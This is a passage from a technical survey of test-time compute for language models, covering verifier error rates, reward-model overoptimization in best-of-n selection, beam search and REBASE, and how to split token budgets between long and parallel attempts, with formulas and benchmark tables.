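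Iyengar measured a different error rate on the same kind of data, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and found that it rises with the model's ability. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

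Resampling can also do harm if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the compute used. Easy problems produce an accepted answer early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. If 22% of accepted answers are correct, the limit given above, and the penalty is 1, submitting an accepted answer loses 0.56 on average.

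A system can check each sample several times instead of drawing more samples, but this helps only if the checker's errors differ between calls. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single call multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and by 1.03 for correct ones, so accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the majority verdict accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, which raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

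Those judge calls use compute that could have gone to more samples. Iyengar counted each call as one generation and held the total budget fixed. Judging each sample once scored 0.1 points below the best split between samples and judge calls on MATH-500, and 2.6 points below it on GPQA. Always using nine calls per sample scored 1.7 points below the best split on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA.

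### Optimising a flawed score

Many verifiers give each answer a score, and best-of-n submits the answer with the highest one. A common verifier of this kind is a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. This is riskier than using an accept-or-reject checker, because picking the maximum favours answers whose scores are too high by mistake.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they sampled n answers from a language model, picked the one that a proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then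 fell.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection moved the model's outputs. It is the average, over best-of-n's submissions, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the plain model.

For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Let v be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, v is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random sample. The largest of n such values has density n·v^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the two probabilities. So

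KL = ∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · log(n·v^(n−1)) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence when a model produces a finite set of answers, as real models do. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 for n = 10 to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n can also raise the probability of any single answer at most n-fold, because it can submit an answer only if it appears among the n samples. If the model writes a particular proof once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 will submit it in at most one in a thousand runs, however good the verifier is.

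With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score as

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores.

The score declines slowly after the peak as samples are added, because the gain disappears only at four times the peak's KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 100, some gain would remain until about five million samples. Best-of-n with a reward model is therefore more likely to waste compute than to ruin the answer, at least where this formula holds. But the gold score was itself a model's output, and a proxy trained on real human judgements might fail differently.

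For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse among the top-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the answer with the highest proxy score would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy predicted. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also occurs in training methods that use no separate reward model.

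### When best-of-n is not the best use of samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much a flawed score can cost. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model (the root mean square) on answers that the language model samples. Let π be the model's distribution of answers and π* a better distribution to compare with. They measure the distance between the two by

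C = average of π*(y)/π(y), with y drawn from π*.

Their name for C is also coverage, but it is a different quantity from pass@k. It is large when the good answers are ones that the model rarely writes. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average quality of best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer with an inflated score. The best n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3).

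For any method that uses only samples, their probabilities and their scores, there are cases where the shortfall is at least ¼·√C·ε. Best-of-n cannot always reach this limit, even with the ideal n. Cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 100 lowers the limit by the same factor, but improves the guarantee for best-of-n by a factor of only about 22. Huang and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in some cases.

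Best-of-n does match the general limit, up to a logarithmic factor, when π*(y)/π(y) is bounded for every answer and not just on average. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition. If π* is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, the ratio is 1/p for each of them, so C is also 1/p. The weakness of best-of-n should therefore matter most for tasks where quality varies by degree, such as writing. Even on right-or-wrong questions, best-of-n requires a good choice of n, which depends on p and ε, and these are usually unknown.

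Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It uses a first batch of samples to set a cutoff λ, then goes through a second batch and accepts each answer with probability

(r − λ)/(r_max − λ),

where r is the answer's score and r_max the highest possible score. It never accepts an answer below the cutoff, and it submits the first one it accepts. A very high score improves an answer's chances but does not guarantee that it wins, which limits the damage from a single inflated score. The method matches the general limit up to a constant, and its guarantee does not get worse as n grows. On GSM8K, best-of-n improved and then declined, while this method held steady. It still needs a suitable cutoff, which depends on a setting that the user must tune.

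### How much of the gap current verifiers close

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the score of the selected answers. To compare verifiers, it helps to ask how far each one gets from a random pick to a perfect one:

share recovered = (selected score − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

In Hariri and colleagues' experiment with 80 responses per question, the vote recovered only 17%. The selectors that Brown and colleagues tried on MATH recovered about 20% at 10,000 samples, assuming a single sample scores 27%, the figure from Iyengar.

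Results from 2026 are better, at least for agents that work in a computer terminal. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) drew 32 attempts per task from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They had three models score each attempt from its transcript and submitted the top-scoring one. TBLite has 100 tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89.

| Selector | Score, TBLite | Score, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Share recovered, TBLite | Share recovered, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
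|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Perfect checker | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the closest to a single model working within a budget, since Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts. Selection added 12 to 14 points but required making 32 attempts and reading 32 transcripts. GLM-5.2 was a much better judge, but it is also a far stronger model. Its own single attempts succeeded on 72.8% of the TBLite tasks and 62.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, which are higher rates than it reached by selecting from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts.

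Recognising a correct attempt may be easier in a terminal than elsewhere, because the transcript includes error messages and test results. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), at least one of 16 samples was correct on 68.93% of the hardest problems, but voting selected a correct answer on only 37.99%. This gap grew from 22 points with eight samples to 31 with sixteen. When only one sample was correct, voting selected it 5% of the time and best-of-n 15%. With three or more correct samples, voting did better than best-of-n by eight points. Trained verifiers, critic models and ensembles also fell far short of the share of problems that had at least one correct sample.

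The same selector can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Iyengar tested the score from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, which pools many weak verifiers. On MATH-500 it selected a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the language-model judges. On GPQA its rate was about 43%, worse than a single call to one judge.

The score after selection depends on both the model's ability to generate a correct answer and its ability to select one, so *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends reporting coverage, selection accuracy when a correct answer is present, and the accuracy of the submitted answer. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 produced at least one correct attempt on 85.0% of the tasks and selected a correct one on 76% of those. A random pick would have succeeded on 49% of those same tasks.

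Selection can improve frontier agents less because their single attempts already succeed so often. On one of its benchmarks, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports 76.1% for a single attempt and 84.4% for selection by a perfect checker. Its own method, which compares attempts in pairs, achieves about a quarter of that gain, reaching 78.2%.

A verifier can also work as an agent and gather evidence about each attempt, instead of only reading its transcript. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five existing attempts at each of the 89 tasks. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the transcripts, the selected attempts solved 74 tasks. When the same model worked as an agent, they solved 80. The best published result for transcript scoring, which used a different model, was about 78. The agent's extra work also uses inference compute, so at a fixed budget the six-task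 gain should be compared with the gain from spending that compute on more attempts.

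## Searching over partial solutions

A tree search has to score unfinished solutions. The scores usually come from a process verifier, a model trained to judge each step of a solution. A step is typically a line or a paragraph.

### Beam search

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of beam search with two settings. N is the number of candidates at each step, and M is the number of continuations each surviving candidate gets.

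1. The model writes N different first steps.
2. The verifier scores each one.
3. The search keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The model writes M different next steps for each survivor, which makes N candidates again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions are complete, and then a vote or the verifier's scores decide which answer to submit.

With N = 16, M = 4 and solutions of ten 50-token steps, the model writes 16 × 10 × 50 = 8,000 tokens, as many as for sixteen independent solutions. But after each scoring round, the search discards twelve of the sixteen candidates and branches from the other four. The verifier also has to read 8,000 tokens if it stores its earlier computation, or 44,000 if it rereads each solution from the beginning at every step.

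### A small tree worked by hand

In the Game of 24, the numbers 4, 4, 10 and 10 have only one solution, (10 × 10 − 4) / 4. Suppose the model writes four possible first steps, and the verifier scores them by how close the remaining numbers look to 24.

| Opening | Numbers left | Score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 = 20 | 4, 4, 20 | 0.8 | No |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6, 10 | 0.7 | No |
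| 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10, 10 | 0.4 | No |
| 10 × 10 = 100 | 4, 4, 100 | 0.2 | Yes |

If each of the three steps takes 50 tokens, finishing all four solutions takes 600 tokens. Dropping the two lowest-scoring openings after the first step cuts this to 400. Beam search with N = 4 and M = 2 would use the 200 saved tokens to generate a second continuation for each survivor.

Here the search has dropped the only opening that works. Adding 20 and 4 gives 24 but leaves a 4 unused. More compute on the two openings it kept cannot solve the puzzle.

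With a better verifier, beam search can succeed more often using the same 600 tokens. Suppose that after 10 × 10 the model continues with 100 − 4 half the time and always finishes correctly from there. Four separate solutions, one from each opening, include a correct one 50% of the time. If beam search keeps the right opening, it tries two continuations from it and finds the solution 75% of the time, provided the verifier makes no later mistakes. If the right opening survives with probability q, beam search succeeds with probability 0.75q, so it beats separate solutions only if q is above two thirds.

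Longer solutions involve more pruning decisions. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping the only correct path at each decision, it has only about a 60% chance of keeping it through ten. Most problems have several correct paths, so losing one is less likely to make the search fail than it is in this puzzle.

### Other ways to grow the tree

In tree of thoughts, the language model both proposes the steps and judges them. The search can advance all branches together, as beam search does, or follow one branch until it fails and then back up. Judging uses many of the tokens and made up roughly four fifths of the cost when Wang and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4.

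Diverse verifier tree search divides the N candidates among N/M separate subtrees. At each step, it generates M candidates in each subtree and keeps the best one. It uses the same number of tokens as beam search. In beam search, all the surviving candidates may descend from one opening, whereas here an opening with an inflated score can fill only one subtree. However, the method continues to extend subtrees in which every candidate looks bad.

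Monte Carlo tree search, which is well known from game-playing programs, returns to the top of the tree many times. On each pass it moves down by choosing the child s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = Q(s) + c · √(ln V(parent) / V(s)),

where Q is the average quality found below s so far, V counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has neglected. With c = 1 and ten visits to the parent, a child with Q = 0.8 and eight visits gets 1.34, while a child with Q = 0.6 and two visits gets 1.67 and is explored next. When the search reaches a node with no children, it has the model write several next steps, estimates their value and averages the result into Q for every node on the path back up.

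One way to estimate a step's value is lookahead, in which the model continues from that step to see where it leads. Looking three steps ahead means writing four steps to judge one, so Liu and colleagues left out lookahead methods. A process verifier can supply the estimate without lookahead, but the search still uses many tokens on paths that never become complete answers. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Inference Scaling Laws* that Monte Carlo tree search often uses dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods.

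Wu and colleagues designed REBASE (reward balanced search) to avoid this waste. It starts with N first steps, like beam search, but then divides the continuations in proportion to the scores. A candidate with score R_j gets

W_j = round( B · exp(R_j/T) / Σ_k exp(R_k/T) )

continuations, where B is N minus the number of solutions already finished, and T controls how strongly the scores count. With T = 0.1, the setting in their experiments, and B = 4, candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 get 3, 1, 0 and 0 continuations. If the scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, each candidate gets one. REBASE therefore prunes hard when the verifier sees a clear difference and hardly at all when it doesn't, whereas beam search always drops the same fraction.

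### REBASE against plain sampling

Wu and colleagues compared REBASE with independent sampling on 500 competition problems from MATH. In both cases they chose the answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its verifier score. The models are now out of date. Compute is in units of 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per question.

| Model | Strategy | Solutions | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
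| Mistral-7B | Sampling | 256 | 8.70 | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.36 | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | Sampling | 256 | 10.0 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.48 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Sampling | 64 | 12.1 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 7.08 | 49.2% |

REBASE scored higher with less compute for all three models. When both methods produced 32 solutions, REBASE led by 5.3 points with Mistral-7B, using 25% more compute, and by 3.3 points with Llemma-7B, using 18% more. On the easier GSM8K problems, it led by 0.7 points with Mistral-7B and 1.9 with Llemma-7B. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, its lead shrank from 6.6 points with 8 solutions to 2.4 with 64.

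Monte Carlo tree search did worse than sampling at every budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that lookahead made it use a lot of compute. But their appendix describes a version in which the verifier scored new steps directly, so it seems more likely that, as they also suggest, the search left many solutions unfinished and there were few votes to count.

The compute figures appear to leave out the verifier, because they are identical for a plain majority vote, which needs no verifier, and for best-of-n, which had a 34-billion-parameter model score every solution. Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so this verifier uses about five times as much compute to read a token as a 7B model uses to write it. The omission hardly affects the table, because both strategies used the verifier on all their solutions, but it matters a great deal in a comparison with plain voting. With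 the verifier included, 32 REBASE solutions from Llemma-7B take about as much compute as 220 plain samples, while the plain vote that scored 41.0% used only 32. Wu and colleagues also found that the 7B model with REBASE beat the 34B model with a plain vote at every budget, but the 7B system included a 34B verifier.

### A 3B model against a 405B model

Liu and colleagues tested best-of-n, beam search and diverse verifier tree search on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using seven process verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In their best-known comparison, Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.6% on 500 MATH problems, and Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4%. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, they scored 30.0% and 23.3%, a difference of two problems.

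The larger model gave a single greedy answer, without voting or search. The paper reports inference compute of 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model, and it does not list the verifier's compute separately. If the first figure covers only the 3B model's tokens, adding even the smallest verifier in the study would raise it to about 4.6 × 10¹⁷, and adding the largest would raise it to about 77 × 10¹⁷. In that case, the claim that the small model won with less inference compute holds only if the verifier is left out.

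A model's own majority-vote score is the more useful baseline for measuring how much its performance varies with inference strategy. The last column gives the score Liu and colleagues report for the best-suited strategy, which can be best-of-n.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Best-suited strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% |
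| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The search's lead over the vote falls from 27 points for the weakest model to under 5 for the strongest. Part of this lead comes from the verifier's ability rather than from how the search spends tokens. The 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B matches a result reported elsewhere in the paper with a 72B verifier. With a 7B verifier, the score was 88.0%, which reduces the lead from 7.4 points to 4.4.

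A poor verifier can eliminate search's lead. With Llama-3.1-8B, search improved as the budget grew when the verifier came from the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math families. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, search scored below a plain majority vote and usually below best-of-n with the same verifier. Liu and colleagues trained none of these verifiers on output from the models they tested, and a verifier often misjudges text unlike its training data. Such misjudgements affect which solutions the model writes during a search, whereas in best-of-n they affect only the final choice.

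One of their examples asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Beam search with one RLHFlow verifier returned 660, which contains a forbidden digit. The verifier had scored the step that produced this answer 0.87 out of 1. With another verifier from the same family, beam search found the correct answer, 2220. The first solution took 890 tokens and the second 2,419. In general, searches with the second verifier used nearly twice as many tokens for the same model and N, because that verifier favoured longer steps. Searches with equal N can therefore use different amounts of compute.

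The best strategy also varied with the model. Search beat best-of-n for small models, but best-of-n was better for large ones, and for the 72B model it was better at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues think that strong models make fewer errors in intermediate steps, so checking each step with a verifier helps them less.

### Why a wider search can hurt

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied what happens when the search picks the best of many noisy scores. Suppose each score is a candidate's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. One candidate is correct, and its quality is higher by Δ than that of the other n − 1. Its score is accurate on average. But the highest of the wrong candidates' scores is too high on average, because the highest score tends to belong to a candidate with a lucky error. For large n, the excess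 is about

σ · √(2 log(n − 1)).

This overestimation bias exceeds the real advantage Δ once n is larger than

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit n̂ is very sensitive to the verifier's noise σ. If Δ is 1.5 times σ, n̂ is about 4, and halving σ raises n̂ to about 91.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that a search with more than n̂ candidates should do worse than a single sample, but their derivation doesn't quite show this because it assumes that every additional candidate is wrong. In practice, additional candidates are about as likely to be correct as the first. If the scorer's errors are independent and of equal size, picking the highest-scoring candidate still helps, as Gao and colleagues showed for best-of-n. Accuracy falls below that of a single sample only if the scorer's errors are larger for some candidates than for others, or favour a certain kind of wrong answer, such as one that reads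 fluently.

The experiment used 5,975 questions from ten subjects. At each step, beam search with width k kept k partial solutions and generated k continuations of each, for up to k² candidates. The two scorers were the model's own perplexity, which is low for text the model assigns high probability, and the Math-Shepherd process verifier.

| Model | Scorer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
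| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifier | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verifier | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Verifier | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

With perplexity, a wider beam didn't help Qwen and seems to have hurt the other two models, although the standard errors at width 4 are about three points. The reason may be that competing candidates often had nearly equal scores. In the high school biology logs, the top two were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of the selections, and in one case a wrong path scored better than the correct one by 0.009.

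The verifier's gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points are not compute-matched, since the widest beam generated up to sixteen times as many candidates per step as a single sample. The experiment also didn't include a majority vote with the same number of tokens. For Mistral, going from width 2 to width 4 quadrupled the number of candidates and added 0.4 points. The experiment stopped at width 4, so nobody has yet found the width at which the verifier's gains would reverse.

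Scoring partial solutions by the model's own probabilities sometimes works. In *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried it on 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-7B. Sampling scored 32.6% at temperature 1 and 50.8% at temperature 0.25, while beam search scored 57.0% with 16 candidates and 60.0% with 24. Widening the beam this way helped three of the four models they tested.

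Improving the scorer helped more than widening the beam. Tan and colleagues had the model compute how probable each partial answer would be after a label describing the reasoning as excellent and after one describing it as wrong. They added the difference to the usual score. With 16 candidates, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.0% or 64.0%, depending on the weight given to the difference. The wider, 24-candidate beam used about 1.7 times as many tokens and took slightly longer. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the improved scorer reached 43.6% or 48.0%, compared with 39.1% for the wider beam. The study had no majority-vote baseline, so it doesn't show whether search is the best use of the budget.

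### When theory guarantees an improvement

In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the search estimates token probabilities by sampling, scores partial answers by those probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. Let p be the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct next token anywhere in an answer of L tokens. Plain beam search can need on the order of 1/p² samples at each position to keep the correct answer alive. A modified version that first discards rarely sampled tokens needs a number that grows roughly as 1/p. The chance of losing the correct answer is then at most

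L · exp(−Np / 2L²) + (2/pb) · exp(−κ²Np / 48),

where N is the number of samples per position, b is the number of partial answers kept and κ comes from the main assumption.

That assumption is demanding. At every length, the correct beginning must have an average log-probability per token at least κ higher than that of any other beginning. If another beginning differs only in its last token, at position t, the correct token must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as the alternative. With κ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 150 at the fiftieth token. The correct token is therefore always the most probable one, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would find the answer without any search.

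The guarantee still shows an advantage over best-of-n with ordinary sampling. If each token has a 0.8 probability of being correct, a fully correct 50-token answer comes up about once in 70,000 samples, whereas beam search only needs to sample the correct token at each position. But the theorem requires at least 96/(κ²p) samples per position, which is 12,000 for κ = 0.1 and p = 0.8.

More search also cannot remove the reward model's error in the final choice. The bound on that error grows as the complete correct answer becomes less probable, so it can grow exponentially with the answer's length. In a case that He and colleagues construct without the main assumption, a beam of width one loses the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. Their results do not cover process verifiers, so they cannot explain the gains that Wu and colleagues or Liu and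 colleagues measured.

### Search with models that already reason at length

A model can do some search within a long chain of thought by dropping an approach partway through and trying another. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on such chains, scored 92.4% on MATH and 63.3% on AIME 2024 with a single answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size without that training, scored 91.0% and 36.7% with external search or selection and a 72B verifier. On the harder problems, external methods did not make up for the lack of training in long reasoning.

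The reasoning model itself scored higher with the strategy that Liu and colleagues judged best for it, reaching 95.2% on MATH and 83.3% on AIME, where the gain was six problems. But this compares many attempts with one, and the strategy may have been best-of-n, so the result doesn't show that pruning partial solutions helped.

The 2026 experiments leave the question open because none of them compares search with a majority vote on a reasoning model at equal total compute. Dalal and colleagues used ordinary models from 2024. Tan and colleagues included the newer Qwen3.5 models but capped answers at 3,072 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning.

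Search may help such models less. Its lead over voting was already small for the strongest ordinary model that Liu and colleagues tested. Process verifiers may also work poorly on long reasoning, since the solutions used to train the two RLHFlow verifiers averaged only 237 and 333 tokens. And if a verifier penalises a wrong step, the search may prune a chain of thought that would have corrected the mistake a few paragraphs later.

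## One long attempt, many short ones, or a choice by difficulty

A model can use its token budget serially, on one long attempt in which each step can build on earlier steps, or in parallel, on several independent attempts. If k parallel attempts split B tokens equally, each gets B/k tokens.

The better choice depends on how much depth an attempt needs, meaning how many tokens it must spend in sequence before it can succeed. Let p(L) be the probability that an attempt of at most L tokens solves a certain problem. If a perfect checker chooses the answer, ten short attempts beat one long one when

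1 − (1 − p(B/10))^10 > p(B).

If the long attempt succeeds 60% of the time, each of the ten short attempts needs only an 8.8% chance of success for at least one to succeed as often. But if solving the problem takes at least B/5 tokens, p(B/10) is zero and all ten fail.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, is an example of the second kind. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would presumably all have failed, despite using 100 million tokens in total. Across its cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run were roughly proportional to the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens in a single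 attempt.

The unit of compute matters here too, because the work of attention, the step in which the model processes the preceding text, grows with the square of the length. One chain of 100,000 tokens takes ten times as much attention work as ten chains of 10,000, so a comparison at equal tokens gives the long attempt more computation than the short ones. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that with responses of about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took around four hours on 256 A100 processors. Its method therefore spreads the reasoning at test time over parallel threads, each of which checks and refines its own work.

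### Problems that need a long chain

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems on which short attempts are nearly useless. The model gets a list of connections between points, along with a starting point and two possible destinations, and must find which destination the starting point connects to. In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths of length L. The analysis treats a chain of thought as a series of lookups, each revealing the neighbours of one point.

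The model can determine the answer in L − 1 lookups by following the path from the start. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, what it has seen is equally likely under both answers, so a single attempt is right exactly half the time, and so is a vote over a million such attempts.

In a second version, the route has d stages, and each stage offers a short branch of length ℓ and a long one of length 2ℓ that look the same at the start. An attempt with slightly more than 2dℓ lookups almost always succeeds if d is large. With fewer than 1.5dℓ lookups, its advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a reliable vote needs exponentially more attempts. Cutting the lookups by a little over a quarter is enough to cause this, even though the attempt could still cover the shortest route, which has length dℓ.

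Lookups are only a stand-in for what a language model does, and the argument linking the two is informal. A separate theorem applies directly to language models of the usual design, but it covers only chains of constant length and rests on an unproved assumption from complexity theory. The experiments agree with the theory. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved such problems by majority vote, offsetting a small cut in chain length required, within a certain range, a large increase in the number of chains.

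Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B on long sequences of simple steps. Voting over direct answers, using as many tokens as a chain of thought, did slightly better than a single direct answer but much worse than the chain of thought. *L1* (2025), which trained a model to control the length of its reasoning, found that voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning with the same number of tokens.

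Short attempts compare better with long ones on programming tasks that have public tests, because the tests help to select a working program. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning against eight without it. The eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench, with similar running time and energy use. On HumanEval+, they scored 1.3 points lower and took longer. On MBPP+, the scores differed by no more than 0.2 points, and the eight attempts used less than half the time and energy.

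### Matching the strategy to the difficulty

In the best-known study of this choice, Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model now long out of date, on 500 competition problems from MATH. Prompting alone did not make the model good at revising or verifying, so they fine-tuned one version to revise answers and another to score individual steps.

The revision model was trained on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, taken from 64 sampled answers per question, with preference given to wrong answers whose text resembled the correct one. At test time the model wrote up to 64 answers in a row, with the latest four as input each time. Accuracy rose along the chain, but about 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so a vote or a verifier had to choose among all the answers in the chain. Serial revision narrowly beat parallel sampling from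 the same model. The comparison measured compute by the number of answers written, which leaves out the processing of earlier answers as input.

A budget of 128 answers can also cover a mixture, such as 16 separate chains of eight answers each. A single chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, and a mixture worked best on hard ones. Snell and colleagues suggest that a first answer to an easy question is usually on the right track and needs only small corrections, while a hard question may call for a different approach.

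Beam search beat best-of-n at small budgets and often lost to it at larger ones, up to 256 samples. The comparison also depended on difficulty. On the easiest questions, beam search got worse as the budget grew, probably because it favored solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On fairly hard questions, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions.

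To make their formula for the best settings usable, Snell and colleagues replaced the individual question with its difficulty level b:

θ(b, N) = argmax over θ of average accuracy on the questions in level b, with settings θ and budget N.

They drew 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share of correct answers. In a second version, they sorted the questions by the verifier's average score, which requires no answer key. They chose the best settings for each group on half of its questions, measured accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

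Choosing the mix of revisions and parallel samples this way beat best-of-n while using about a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. For search, 16 samples nearly matched best-of-n with 64.

These budgets leave out the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty. With those included, the 64-sample strategy uses 2,112 samples per question, more than eight times as many as the best-of-n it beat. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission and note that a system could use the same computation both to estimate difficulty and to answer. Even so, 2,048 samples exceed every budget they tested. Their result shows how much a system would gain if estimating difficulty took no extra compute, but not whether it can get a good enough estimate within the budget.

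They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, which gave a single greedy answer. Training a model with N parameters on D₁ tokens takes about 6ND₁ operations, and generating D₂ tokens with it takes about 2ND₂. Making the model M times larger multiplies both. If the small model spends the same total but puts all of the extra into inference, it can multiply its inference compute by

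M + 3(M − 1) · D₁/D₂.

With M = 14, the result depends heavily on how much text the model will produce over its lifetime.

| Tokens generated ÷ tokens in training | Inference multiplier for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and when the ratio was low, while the large model did better on the hardest questions and when the ratio was high. The last row is the closest to a cap on inference alone, because such a cap ignores the compute used in training. In that row, a user who could choose either model would often do better with the larger one.

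Snell and colleagues recommend serial work for easy questions, while the graph problems and The Last Ones need it because they are deep, meaning that they take many steps even when the model knows how to do each one. Depth differs from difficulty in Snell's sense, where a hard question is one the model rarely answers correctly, although every attempt is short and complete. Parallel attempts help when success rates are low, provided each attempt is long enough to finish.

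### Splitting the budget of a frontier agent

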